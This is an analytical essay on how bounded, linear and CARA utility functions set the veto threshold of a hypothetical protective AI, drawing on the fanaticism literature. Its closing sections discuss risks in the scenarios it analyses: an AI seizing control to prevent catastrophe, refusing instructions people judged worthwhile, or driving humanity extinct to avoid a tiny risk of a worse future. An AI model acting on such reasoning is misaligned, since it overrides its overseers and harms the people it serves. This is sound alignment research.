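# Bounded utility functions and the vetoes of a protective AI

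## What a protective AI's veto is and how expected utility decides it

A protective AI is an advanced artificial intelligence that is charged with preventing catastrophes and can block human projects it judges too dangerous. Nobody has built one. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) explores building an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. Its task would be to delay the Singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) forever, or until people better understood how to make it go well. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* says that such a system might also prevent any technological development that would hinder it. According to the entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly AI.

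One of those problems is how the system should weigh a small chance of disaster against an ordinary benefit. A veto is the AI's decision to block a project, which leaves things as they would be without the project. An AI that blocked every project with any risk would block everything, so it needs a way to trade risk against benefit. The usual way is to weigh each outcome by its probability. This works well for ordinary risks but gives strange results for very large ones, because a big enough loss can justify a veto at almost any probability. One proposed remedy is a bounded utility function, whose values stay between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

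### Expected utility, value and utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that follows expected utility theory picks the option with the highest sum. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The risky charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so an agent that counts every life equally gives to it. The average is still ten if the risky charity has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, or a 10^−26 chance of saving 10^27, though by then many people feel that something has gone wrong.

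The value of an outcome here is the number of good lives in it, with lives of suffering counted as negative. Utility is the number that the decision rule assigns to that value, not a measure of welfare. It can be any increasing function of value (Wilkinson 2020, *In defence of fanaticism*), so a better outcome always gets a higher utility, but the ten-billionth good life may add less utility than the first.

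The shape of the utility function matters only when there is risk. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) compares saving 10 lives for sure with an even chance of saving 9 or 11. If utility is the number of lives saved, the two options have equal expected utility. If utility is the square root of that number, the sure option has the higher expected utility, about 3.162 compared with 3.158. An agent with the square-root function may just be averse to risk, without thinking that the eleventh person matters less than the tenth.

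Linear utility, where utility equals value, is the natural place to start. Utilitarians hold that improving a thousand lives is a thousand times as good as improving one, and according to Beckstead and Thomas, the best-supported versions of utilitarianism also rank risky options by their expected value.

### The rule for one project

Suppose that the world contains w = ten billion good lives, and that a project would add the equivalent of b = one million more if it went well. With probability p it goes badly and costs L lives. These figures are invented for illustration and come from no source; the thresholds that follow are arithmetic on them. The AI has two options:

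- **Veto:** welfare stays at w.
- **Permit:** welfare becomes w + b with probability 1 − p, and w − L with probability p.

Under linear utility, vetoing has an expected utility of w. Permitting has an expected utility of

(1 − p)(w + b) + p(w − L) = w + (1 − p)b − pL.

The w appears on both sides and drops out. What remains is a comparison between the expected gain, (1 − p)b, and the expected loss, pL. The AI vetoes when pL is greater than (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

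p > b/(b + L).

The right-hand side is the veto threshold, p*: the probability of catastrophe above which the AI vetoes this project.

In the first case, a catastrophe kills everyone in this world, a loss of 10^10 lives, and the threshold is about 1 in 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is ten million lives against an expected gain of just under one million, so the AI blocks the project. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only 100,000 lives, so the AI lets the project go ahead. Few people would object to a protective AI that behaved like this, though some would want it to be stricter.

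The picture changes as L grows.

| Possible loss L, in good lives | Veto threshold p* for b = one million |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^15 | about 10^−9 |
| 10^20 | about 10^−14 |
| 10^30 | about 10^−24 |

When L is much larger than b, the threshold is very nearly b/L, so every tenfold increase in the possible loss divides the threshold by ten. A probability of 10^−24 is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads eighty times in a row. Making the project better hardly helps, because even a project worth ten billion good lives, enough to double the welfare of this world, would have a threshold of only 10^−20 against a loss of 10^30.

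A loss of 10^30 takes total welfare far below zero, so it must involve suffering on an enormous scale; deaths among the ten billion people in the example could not account for it. An AI could also reach a loss that large by counting the future people who would never live if humanity died out, but then w should include those people from the start. Under linear utility the threshold is the same on both readings because w cancels, but w will not cancel once utility is bounded.

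### Why such small probabilities matter

The astronomical figures come mostly from estimates of how many people could live in the future. The best-known estimate is in Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which considers how many lives a civilisation could support if it spread through the surrounding galaxies. On the paper's more generous assumptions, with minds running on computers, the total is well over 10^30. Suffering could presumably reach a similar scale, since those lives could be bad instead of good. These estimates are speculative, but they still matter under the linear rule, because an AI that gives them even a modest chance of being right has to multiply that chance by the estimated number of lives.

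The AI could be very confident that most projects will not lead to anything so terrible, but evidence about the world almost never justifies the confidence that a threshold of 10^−24 requires. Suppose the AI has an excellent argument that a new industrial process is harmless, and puts the chance of a mistake in that argument at one in a billion. Suppose also that, if there is a mistake, the chance that it conceals an astronomical catastrophe is one in a billion. The combined probability is 10^−18, still a million times the threshold. To get below the threshold, the AI would have to trust its physics, its model of the project and its own reasoning more than anything in its experience could justify. It could treat very small probabilities as zero, but then it would be following a different decision rule.

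### Fanaticism and its negative form

Philosophers call the underlying view fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any finite value v, and any probability ε above zero, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness. Linear utility implies fanaticism, because we can always choose a V greater than v/ε.

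That is the positive form, which concerns prizes. An AI that was fanatical only in this sense might approve a ruinous project because it had a minute chance of producing paradise. In the negative form, for any sure loss, however large, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite loss so great that accepting the sure loss is better than taking that chance of the greater one. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, a negatively reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering rather than face an arbitrarily small probability of sufficiently many more.

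The negative form of fanaticism applies to vetoes, as we can see by measuring losses from the world in which the project succeeds, at w + b. A veto is then a sure loss of b, while permission is a gamble that loses b + L with probability p. Under linear utility the AI vetoes when b is smaller than p(b + L), which is the same rule as before. The veto threshold is therefore b/(b + L), the sure loss divided by the possible one. A negatively fanatical AI will give up any benefit, however large and however certain, if the alternative carries some chance of a bad enough catastrophe.

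The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people too large to write down with all the atoms in the known universe. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. His Pascal thinks the mugger has one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his word, but hands over his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, once the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

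Yudkowsky was concerned about machines. A person dismisses the mugger by reflex, but an AI that calculates probabilities strictly has no such reflex unless somebody builds one in, and its calculation may well favour the mugger. In the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses probability as its shortest description gets longer, but a short description can contain a huge number. Changing 10^30 to 10^300 in a story about a catastrophe adds only one digit, so the story becomes a little less probable while the loss becomes 10^270 times larger.

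Vetoes carry remote dangers too, since the blocked project might have averted some other disaster. So p in the example is best read as the extra probability of catastrophe that permission adds. But counting the remote dangers on both sides helps only if they cancel almost exactly, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should. With L at 10^30, a difference of 10^−24 between their probabilities is enough to outweigh a million good lives. If blocking carried the greater remote danger, the AI would favour the project just as firmly, even if the project's ordinary effects were plainly harmful. The linear rule therefore implies that the AI's most far-fetched estimates settle nearly every case, though not strictly that the AI blocks everything. An AI whose job is to look for catastrophes may well produce estimates that support a veto.

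### The case for accepting the fanatical verdict

Wilkinson thinks that fanaticism is correct, for reasons that do not assume expected value theory, so a veto at 10^−24 is not obviously a malfunction.

He begins by attacking the intuition that tiny probabilities cannot matter, arguing that people judge small probabilities badly. He cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people round 1% down to zero, their feeling that 10^−24 cannot matter may deserve little respect. I find this only partly persuasive as an argument about vetoes, since a mistake about 1% does not show that ignoring 10^−24 is a mistake.

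His next argument proceeds by small steps, and Beckstead and Thomas note that a parallel one works for losses. A 99.9999% chance of losing ten billion lives seems worse than losing a million for certain. Reducing the probability by another millionth and raising the loss to 10^20 lives seems to make the prospect worse again. After about 55 million such steps, the probability is below 10^−24. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, then a chance of less than 10^−24 of some finite loss (perhaps far more than 10^30 lives) is worse than the certain loss of a million. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step, no increase in the loss could make up for a tiny reduction in its probability. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find this easy to accept.

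He puts more weight on a principle he calls Scale Independence, which says that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The linear rule satisfies this, since multiplying b and L by a thousand leaves b/(b + L) unchanged. Now suppose an AI that is not negatively fanatical would refuse to sacrifice a project worth a million lives to avoid a loss with probability 10^−20, however large the loss. If it would sacrifice a project worth one life to avoid some sufficiently large loss at that probability, then multiplying every value by a million reverses its verdict, which violates Scale Independence.

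If it would not, and would not sacrifice even a thousandth of a life, then there must be two probabilities between 10^−20 and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no loss at the lower one is worse than a trivial loss at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such sensitivity to small differences in probability absurd, and it would be awkward in practice for an AI whose probabilities are only estimates. Defenders of bounded utility will normally reject Scale Independence instead, and say that the size of the stakes is a legitimate reason to judge differently. Wilkinson also argues from events that no choice can affect, and he considers that argument even stronger.

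The case against fanaticism is also serious. Kosonen shows that some of the principles used to derive fanaticism conflict with one another, or with fanaticism itself, once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. In her example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of tosses. The expected prize is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a ticket for this game to any finite number of lives. If the fanatic instead holds a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra life in every prize, then whatever it wins, it will pay $100 to exchange its winnings for a ticket to the ordinary game. Foreseeing this, it will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, even though it could have kept the better ticket for free by declining every offer. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive, and she leaves open how far puzzles about infinite gambles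 bear on finite choices, such as a veto over a project with two possible outcomes.

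## How a bound limits the weight of astronomical losses

Under linear utility, the veto threshold falls towards zero as the possible loss grows, because the last life lost counts as much as the first. A bounded utility function limits how much utility can be lost, however many people die. For any worthwhile project, there is therefore a probability of catastrophe below which no loss, however large, justifies a veto.

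### The general veto threshold

The AI has the same two options as before, but it now applies a utility function u to each amount of welfare. A veto has utility u(w). Permission has an expected utility of

(1 − p)u(w + b) + p·u(w − L).

The AI vetoes when u(w) is the larger of the two. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold for any increasing utility function:

p* = [u(w + b) − u(w)] / [u(w + b) − u(w − L)].

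The numerator is the utility the project adds if it goes well, and the denominator is the gap in utility between success and catastrophe. If utility equals value, the formula reduces to b/(b + L), the linear threshold.

Now suppose that u has a floor, m. However large L becomes, u(w − L) cannot drop below m, so the bottom line cannot exceed u(w + b) − m. It follows that

p* ≥ [u(w + b) − u(w)] / [u(w + b) − m].

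L does not appear on the right-hand side. For a given project in a given world, the right-hand side is a fixed positive number, and the AI has no reason to veto the project if the chance of catastrophe is below it. This is the sense in which a bound acts as a brake. (Only the floor appears in the formula, which matters for functions that have a limit on one side only.)

The limit also holds when a project could go wrong in many ways. If p is the total probability of all the bad outcomes, permission is worth at least (1 − p)u(w + b) + pm, whatever those outcomes are. The AI can therefore justify a veto only if the combined probability of the disasters it finds exceeds the limit, however large those disasters are.

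### The threshold in numbers

A simple function with both a ceiling and a floor is

u(w) = w/(K + |w|),

where K is some positive number of good lives. Utility is zero when welfare is zero, approaches 1 as welfare grows and approaches −1 as suffering grows. K sets the scale, since utility is halfway from zero to the ceiling when welfare equals K. In the example K is ten billion, so the world with its ten billion good lives sits exactly at the halfway point. Like w and b, this K is an invented figure, and a different choice would move all the thresholds below, which are again arithmetic on the example.

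The current world has a utility of 0.5, and a successful project adds about 0.000025. If the catastrophe kills everyone, utility falls to zero and the threshold is 0.000025 divided by about 0.5, or 1 in 20,000. If 10^30 lives are lost, utility falls almost to −1, a drop of about 1.5, and the threshold is about 1 in 60,000.

| Possible loss L, in good lives | p* with linear utility | p* with u(w) = w/(K + \|w\|) |
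|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^−4 | 5 × 10^−5 |
| 10^12 | 10^−6 | 1.68 × 10^−5 |
| 10^20 | 10^−14 | 1.67 × 10^−5 |
| 10^30 | 10^−24 | 1.67 × 10^−5 |

Between the second row and the last, the linear threshold falls by eighteen orders of magnitude and the bounded one by less than 1%. The industrial process with a 10^−18 chance of hiding an astronomical catastrophe was a million times too risky for the linear AI. The bounded AI would allow it, because its threshold is more than ten trillion times that chance.

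The first row shows the opposite effect. For a loss of everyone now alive, the bounded AI has the lower threshold and is therefore more cautious, as it is for every loss below about 5.2 × 10^10 lives. This is because each additional life adds less utility than the one before. When the world already holds ten billion good lives, one more adds 2.5 × 10^−11 to utility, while the ten billion that extinction would remove are worth twice as much each on average. The benefit shrinks more than the loss does, so the threshold halves.

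Below zero welfare the curve flattens again, and each further unit of suffering counts for less. At a loss of about 5.2 × 10^10, the average weight of a lost life is back to 2.5 × 10^−11, and beyond that point the bounded AI is more permissive than the linear one. Where the bounded AI is more cautious, the difference is never very large. It peaks at losses of about 1.3 × 10^10, where the bounded threshold is 44% of the linear one. Still, this bounded AI blocks more projects over ordinary extinction risks than the linear one does, so a bound does not necessarily make a protective AI more lenient about everything.

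The limit also depends on what the project is worth. It is about 1 in 60 billion for a project that would add a single good life, and 10% for one that would add ten billion, doubling the world's welfare. The linear AI would refuse to double the world's welfare if there were a 10^−19 chance of losing 10^30 lives, while the bounded AI would accept a 9% chance of the same loss. Many people would find the bounded AI's choice at least as alarming as the linear AI's.

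### Fanaticism and unbounded utility

If the AI maximises expected utility, no other feature of its utility function can substitute for a bound. Beckstead and Thomas give a short proof that, under expected value theory, fanaticism holds exactly when value has no upper bound. Value has no upper bound, in their sense, if for any finite payoff x and any number n, some finite payoff y is worth more than n times as much as x.

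One half of the proof generalises the reason linear utility is fanatical. If value is unbounded, then for any payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for certain.

For the other half, suppose that fanaticism is true, and take any x and any n greater than 1. Then there is some payoff y such that a 1/n chance of y is better than x for certain. This means that the value of y divided by n is greater than the value of x, so y is worth more than n times x. Because n can be as large as we like, value is unbounded.

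The same reasoning applies to utility as well as value, and to losses as well as gains. So an expected-utility maximiser is negatively fanatical exactly when its utility function has no lower bound. A concave but unbounded function, such as the square root or the logarithm, only delays the problem, because a large enough payoff can still make up for any given probability, however small.

Changing the treatment of risk does not remove the need for a bound. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent passes probabilities through a risk function r before using them as weights, so a chance p of y is worth r(p)u(y) instead of p·u(y). Beckstead and Thomas point out that r(p) is still positive, so the product can grow without limit unless u is bounded.

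*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) distinguishes two ways to defend a bound, which are both available because utility need not measure value. The first is to hold that value itself is bounded, so that a trillion more people in agony would scarcely make a terrible world worse. The second is to hold that value is unbounded but the function whose expectation the agent maximises is bounded. The formula for p* is the same either way. The second position is easier to defend for a protective AI, because its designers can bound its decision rule without telling it that victims matter less when there are already many others, though they still have to explain why it should weigh risks as if victims did matter less.

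A bound does not satisfy every intuition against fanaticism either. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that those intuitions, in their full generality, conflict with three plausible principles: that betterness does not run in a circle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that every outcome has a better and a worse alternative. The example function respects all three, so it must violate some of these intuitions. It does so when benefits are small, since the bounded AI still gives up a project worth one life to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous loss.

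### The devil's tickets and the price of the bound

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show the drawback of the bound. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 10^−21, and you die that night.

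Every trade looked like a good one, yet the whole series looks like a disaster. The argument behind the story has two premises:

1. For any chance of a payoff, there is a better prospect that offers a bigger payoff with a slightly lower probability.
2. Betterness is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Together, the two premises give the general form of Wilkinson's step-by-step argument for fanaticism. The first produces a chain of ever less likely prospects, and the second implies that the last prospect in the chain is better than the first.

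The steps cannot keep shrinking so that the chain stalls above some probability. Beckstead and Thomas require that every probability have a small interval on either side of it in which all probabilities count as close to it. When the chain comes near a point where it might stall, one slight step reaches that point and another goes below it.

So every theory must be fanatical, violate transitivity or deny the first premise. Beckstead and Thomas call the last option timidity. On a timid theory, however small a decrease in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease from p to q such that no finite payoff at q is better than x at p. An AI that maximises expected utility cannot violate transitivity, because it ranks its options by a single number. It is timid about gains if its utility function has a ceiling, and about losses if the function has a floor.

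If we apply the example function to years of happy life, starting from nothing, the agent accepts the first thirteen trades, and timidity sets in at the fourteenth. After thirteen trades, it has a 98.7% chance of 10^13 years, a payoff with a utility of about 0.999001. The fourteenth trade would multiply the probability by 0.999. Even if the new payoff had a utility of 1, which no finite number of years reaches, the trade would leave the agent slightly worse off, so it refuses however many years the devil offers.

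That seems sensible, and many people would have stopped earlier. The negative version is harder to accept. Suppose that two projects would each add a million good lives, and that the AI can permit only one of them. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the loss of 10^12 lives. The second has a 1% smaller chance of causing a loss, but the loss would be 10^30 lives. Both risks are below the veto threshold, so the AI would allow either project on its own, but it prefers the second. The smaller catastrophe already takes utility to −0.99, and the larger one can lower it only slightly further, so the AI will risk a loss 10^18 times larger in return for a slightly better chance of avoiding catastrophe. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are, if anything, stronger against timidity about losses than against timidity about gains.

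Another argument against timidity does not depend on finding any single trade attractive. In a hypothetical raffle, a golden ticket with a 10% chance of being drawn sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that no number of lives saved with a probability of 9.9% would be better. A second version of the mechanism saves 10,000 lives, except that it fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. This looks much better than the original. A third version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and it saves nobody if the mechanism fails. If each change is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the final raffle is better than the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

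A defender of the bound has to reject one of these steps. For the example function, again measured from zero, the twentieth step fails. The function ranks keeping one extra life in the case of failure, which has a probability of 0.1%, above raising the number saved from 10^22 to 10^23 in the case of success, which is 99 times more likely. This is hard to justify case by case. The best defense is that a linear rule also has problems at this scale, and a protective AI using a linear rule would face them in ordinary decisions, whenever somebody could tell a story about an astronomical loss. The timid AI goes wrong in this way only when the outcomes are already near a bound.

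### Expected utilities that do not exist

There is also a mathematical argument for bounded utility. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes and utility is unbounded, the sum that defines expected utility may not converge, in which case the AI cannot use it to compare its options. This argument does not rely on intuitions about tiny probabilities, so it also applies to people who accept fanaticism.

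In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) showed that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The result assumes a kind of prior that theorists often use for idealised AI. This prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about the environment, and the probabilities do not shrink faster than some computable function. The assumption is modelled on Solomonoff's prior, which favours hypotheses that short programs can generate.

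De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts on its environment and receives perceptions from it over time. The theorem assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its sequence of perceptions and is unbounded in a computable way, so that a program can find perceptions whose utility provably exceeds any given number. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined if utility is unbounded above, either minus infinity or undefined if it is unbounded below, and undefined if it is unbounded in both directions.

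The proof uses a function B(n), defined as the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list of all programs outputs before halting. B(n) grows faster than any computable function. For each program, de Blanc constructs an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least as much utility as the number the program outputs. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, while their utilities grow like B(n). Infinitely many of the environments therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge to a finite value. More evidence does not help, because these environments all fit the evidence.

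For a protective AI this would be worse than excessive caution, because vetoing and permitting would both have undefined expected utilities and the rule would recommend neither.

The first of de Blanc's four ways out is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions. He thinks the assumption that it depends on perceptions is perhaps the most questionable in his paper, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. A protective AI would presumably care about actual lives, but *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that the sum also diverges when utility is the total welfare of the universe. That paper is an unfinished draft, but the obstacle it describes is the one Yudkowsky noticed in Pascal's mugging: a universe that first computes a huge number and then contains that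 many happy people has a short description.

The second way out is to use an uncomputable utility function. One of de Blanc's examples is unbounded and still has a finite expectation, but its utility is the complexity of the agent's perceptions, which nobody would want a protective AI to maximise. The third is to consider fewer hypotheses. The fourth, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest, is to bound the utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges.

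The third escape has a more moderate form, in which the AI keeps all its hypotheses but gives extreme ones much less probability. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, supposes that each planet is worth one unit of utility and that the chance of exactly n planets is 2^−n. Utility is unbounded, but its expected value is only 2. The post's author replies that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large numbers for being large. The reply is somewhat persuasive, because an AI should learn the size of the universe from evidence. If it adjusts its beliefs about the world to keep expected utility finite, those beliefs may be wrong about other things too.

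Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a Solomonoff-like prior, or even a utility function. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that a coin flip between the next outcome and some fixed baseline is always better than getting the current outcome for certain. Consider a lottery that gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the first outcome with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace every prize, including the baseline, with a coin flip between the baseline and the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But the new lottery gives every prize with the same probability as the old one, so the lottery would have to be better than itself, which is a contradiction.

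The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Christiano constructs a lottery over outcomes that alternate between good and bad, each more than twice as important as the one before. Grouping each good outcome with the bad one that follows it makes every group worse than the baseline, but setting the first good outcome aside and grouping each bad outcome with the good one that follows it makes every group better. The same lottery is therefore both better and worse than the baseline. An AI that counts happy lives and suffering lives without limit faces this contradiction. Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to reject unbounded utility, and that someone who cannot do so should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

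He also raises the obvious objection that people have whatever preferences they have, and a paradox about infinite lotteries does not show that anyone's concern for others has a limit. This objection is stronger for people than for machines, because the designers of a protective AI have to give it some decision rule and can reasonably want one that always returns an answer, even if it matches their own values imperfectly.

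A bound still matters in practice, even though a real AI adds up only finitely many outcomes and any finite sum exists. If utility is unbounded, the AI's verdict can depend on where it stops. One more far-fetched scenario, with a tiny probability and a large enough loss, can reverse a verdict based on a thousand realistic ones. With the example function, utilities lie between −1 and 1, so leaving out scenarios with a total probability of q can change an option's expected utility by at most 2q. An AI with bounded utility can therefore stop its search and know roughly how wrong it might be.

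## Why the lower bound matters as well as the upper one

An astronomical loss can be either a vast good future that fails to arrive or a vast amount of suffering that comes about. The ceiling of a utility function limits how much a lost future can count, but only the floor limits how much suffering can count. The example function has both, so the distinction has made little difference so far. But a recent proposal for cautious AI systems uses a function with a ceiling and no floor. A protective AI with that function could veto far more than one that simply counted lives.

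### Lost futures and vast suffering

Suppose the project is certain to add its million good lives but would eliminate a chance q that humanity one day fills the galaxy with 10^30 good lives. Without the project, welfare would stay at ten billion if that future never happened. (These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, and the thresholds are calculated from them.) Under linear utility, the AI vetoes the project when q is above about 10^−24. Under the example function, the vast future has a utility just below 1 and the present world has a utility of 0.5, so eliminating the chance lowers expected utility by about 0.5q. The project's added lives raise utility by 0.000025, so the AI vetoes only when q is above 1 in 20,000. A larger future could not lower that threshold, because utility never rises above 1.

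The lower bound does not affect this calculation. The case would be different if the AI were already confident of the vast future, because its starting point would be close to the upper bound and a million more lives would add almost nothing.

Suffering needs separate treatment because an upper bound on utility does not limit the weight of very bad outcomes. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* uses "hyperexistential" for the risk of a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If the example function stays the same for positive welfare but becomes the straight line w/K below zero, with no lower bound, a loss of 10^30 lives takes utility to about −10^20, and the veto threshold is 2.5 × 10^−25.

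That is a quarter of the linear threshold, so this AI is four times as strict as one with no bound. The upper bound makes the project's benefit count for less but doesn't change how much the catastrophe counts.

A utility function with a lower bound but no upper bound has the opposite problem. The lower bound would stop remote chances of vast suffering from justifying vetoes, but a remote chance of losing a vast future could still justify one.

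### Doubts about a floor

The main objection to a lower bound is that it makes the AI timid about losses, or "negatively timid" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Such an AI sometimes refuses to exchange a risk of great suffering for a slightly higher risk of a much smaller amount.

Under expected value theory, negative timidity requires a lower bound on value. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is one, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. They also doubt that additional years of happy life have bounded value, but they take that view more seriously and cite Bernard Williams for its classic statement.

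The contrast is plausible within one life. Someone might eventually run out of things worth doing, but it is hard to see why the thousandth year of agony should matter less than the first. The contrast is much weaker across people, since the trillionth happy person enjoys life as much as the first. Anyone who accepts a limit on how many good lives can count has given up the idea that each life matters equally to the decision. The objection also concerns value, and Russell's distinction lets designers bound the decision rule without bounding value. However, the AI would still take the gambles that Beckstead and Thomas find objectionable.

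Arbital gives a reason for something like a floor that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If an AI can identify the outcomes that people dread most, an extortionist can use them as the most effective threat against it. An error that reversed the sign of the AI's goals would also make it pursue those outcomes. Among other things, the page suggests that people who label examples for the AI should give death and anything worse the same label.

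In effect, this puts the floor at extinction. A commenter objects that an AI trained this way would be indifferent between extinction and torment for everyone. The objection is serious for a protective AI, which would have no reason to veto a project that replaced certain extinction with certain torment. The example function avoids this extreme because extinction has a utility of zero and the floor is lower, at −1.

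### What happens with a ceiling and no floor

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a function with only a ceiling in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They recommend training AI systems to have approximately constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, towards resources such as money and computing power. The utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is now the AI's wealth in dollars and α is a positive number that measures how averse to risk it is. Utility approaches 1 as wealth grows, and a larger α makes it do so sooner.

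The purpose is to make misaligned AIs (those with goals that their developers did not intend) prefer modest pay to a risky rebellion. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is neutral about risk, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If it has a CARA function with α = 0.01, about $394 is enough, even if it thinks it has only a 51% chance of being paid. A payment of $394 has a utility of about 0.9806, so a 51% chance of it is worth slightly more than a 50% chance of a utility of 1. Forethought calculates that, if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

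This plan needs an upper bound on the AI's utility, because without one, some prize for successful rebellion would always be large enough to outweigh the wage. The lack of a lower bound matters little while the AI cares only about its own wealth, because wealth seldom falls far below zero and utility then stays between about 0 and 1. It becomes important when the AI cares about something that can fall far below zero.

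Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and one dollar always buys one more blue paperclip or prevents one red one. With α still at 0.01, the AI refuses a gamble that has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing 2,000 red paperclips, no matter how many blue ones it would almost certainly produce otherwise.

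The calculation is short. The blue paperclips cannot be worth more than 1. A score of −2,000 has a utility of 1 − e^20, and e^20 is about 4.9 × 10^8. The expected utility of the gamble is therefore at most

(1 − 10^−8) × 1 + 10^−8 × (1 − e^20) = 1 − 10^−8 × e^20,

which is about −3.9. If refusing leaves the AI with a score of zero, refusing has a utility of zero and is clearly better. A less risk-averse AI would behave in the same way at a larger scale. Forethought thinks that an α of 0.000001 could also make deals affordable, at a price of about $3.94 million. With that α, the same calculation applies to 20 million red paperclips.

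CARA has the same effect on vetoes. Let w be the number of good lives again, and set α at 10^−10 per life, so that the function bends on roughly the same scale as the example function. The general formula for the veto threshold becomes

p* = (1 − e^(−αb)) / (e^(αL) − e^(−αb)).

The threshold no longer depends on the existing welfare w, which is a special property of CARA. The possible loss L is now in an exponent, so the threshold falls much faster as L grows than under linear utility.

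| Possible loss L, in good lives | p* with linear utility | p* with CARA, α = 10^−10 | p* with u(w) = w/(K + \|w\|) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^−4 | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 5 × 10^−5 |
| 10^11 | 10^−5 | 4.5 × 10^−9 | 1.8 × 10^−5 |
| 10^12 | 10^−6 | 3.7 × 10^−48 | 1.7 × 10^−5 |
| 10^20 | 10^−14 | below 10^−4,000,000,000 | 1.7 × 10^−5 |

CARA and the example function give almost the same threshold for the deaths of everyone now alive, so someone who tested the AI only on ordinary extinction risks might not notice that its utility function had no lower bound. But at a loss of a trillion lives, the CARA threshold is far below the one linear utility gives for a loss of 10^30 lives.

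CARA is an extreme case, but every function that is averse to risk at all levels of welfare lacks a floor. Aversion to risk means that each further unit of welfare lost lowers utility by more than the last, so utility must keep falling at least as fast as it fell at the start. A function with a floor must bend the other way somewhere, so that further losses lower utility by less and the AI becomes willing to gamble with them. A designer who asks for an AI that is cautious about everything is therefore asking for a function with no floor.

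### Takeover, disobedience and extinction

Forethought considers two ways an AI like this could be dangerous. It might try to take control to prevent catastrophes, since a successful takeover would let it push their probability towards zero. It might also disobey any instruction that slightly increased the risk of catastrophe.

The second worry is again the veto problem. Forethought imagines giving a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare an instruction that would almost certainly improve human welfare greatly but add a tiny risk of a hellish future. The AI might refuse, even if people judged the risk well worth taking. It might also try to drive humanity extinct to guard against small risks of something worse. Similarly, an AI that cared only about producing safety research might refuse instructions that slightly raised the chance of someone destroying all such research.

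Suppose, using the numbers in the standing example, that humanity will either continue with its ten billion good lives or, with some small probability, enter a future with the equivalent of a trillion lives of suffering. Extinction has a utility of zero under all three functions. The linear AI prefers extinction if the chance of the terrible future is above about 1%. With the example function, the threshold is about a third. With CARA and α at 10^−10, a chance of 10^−43 is more than enough.

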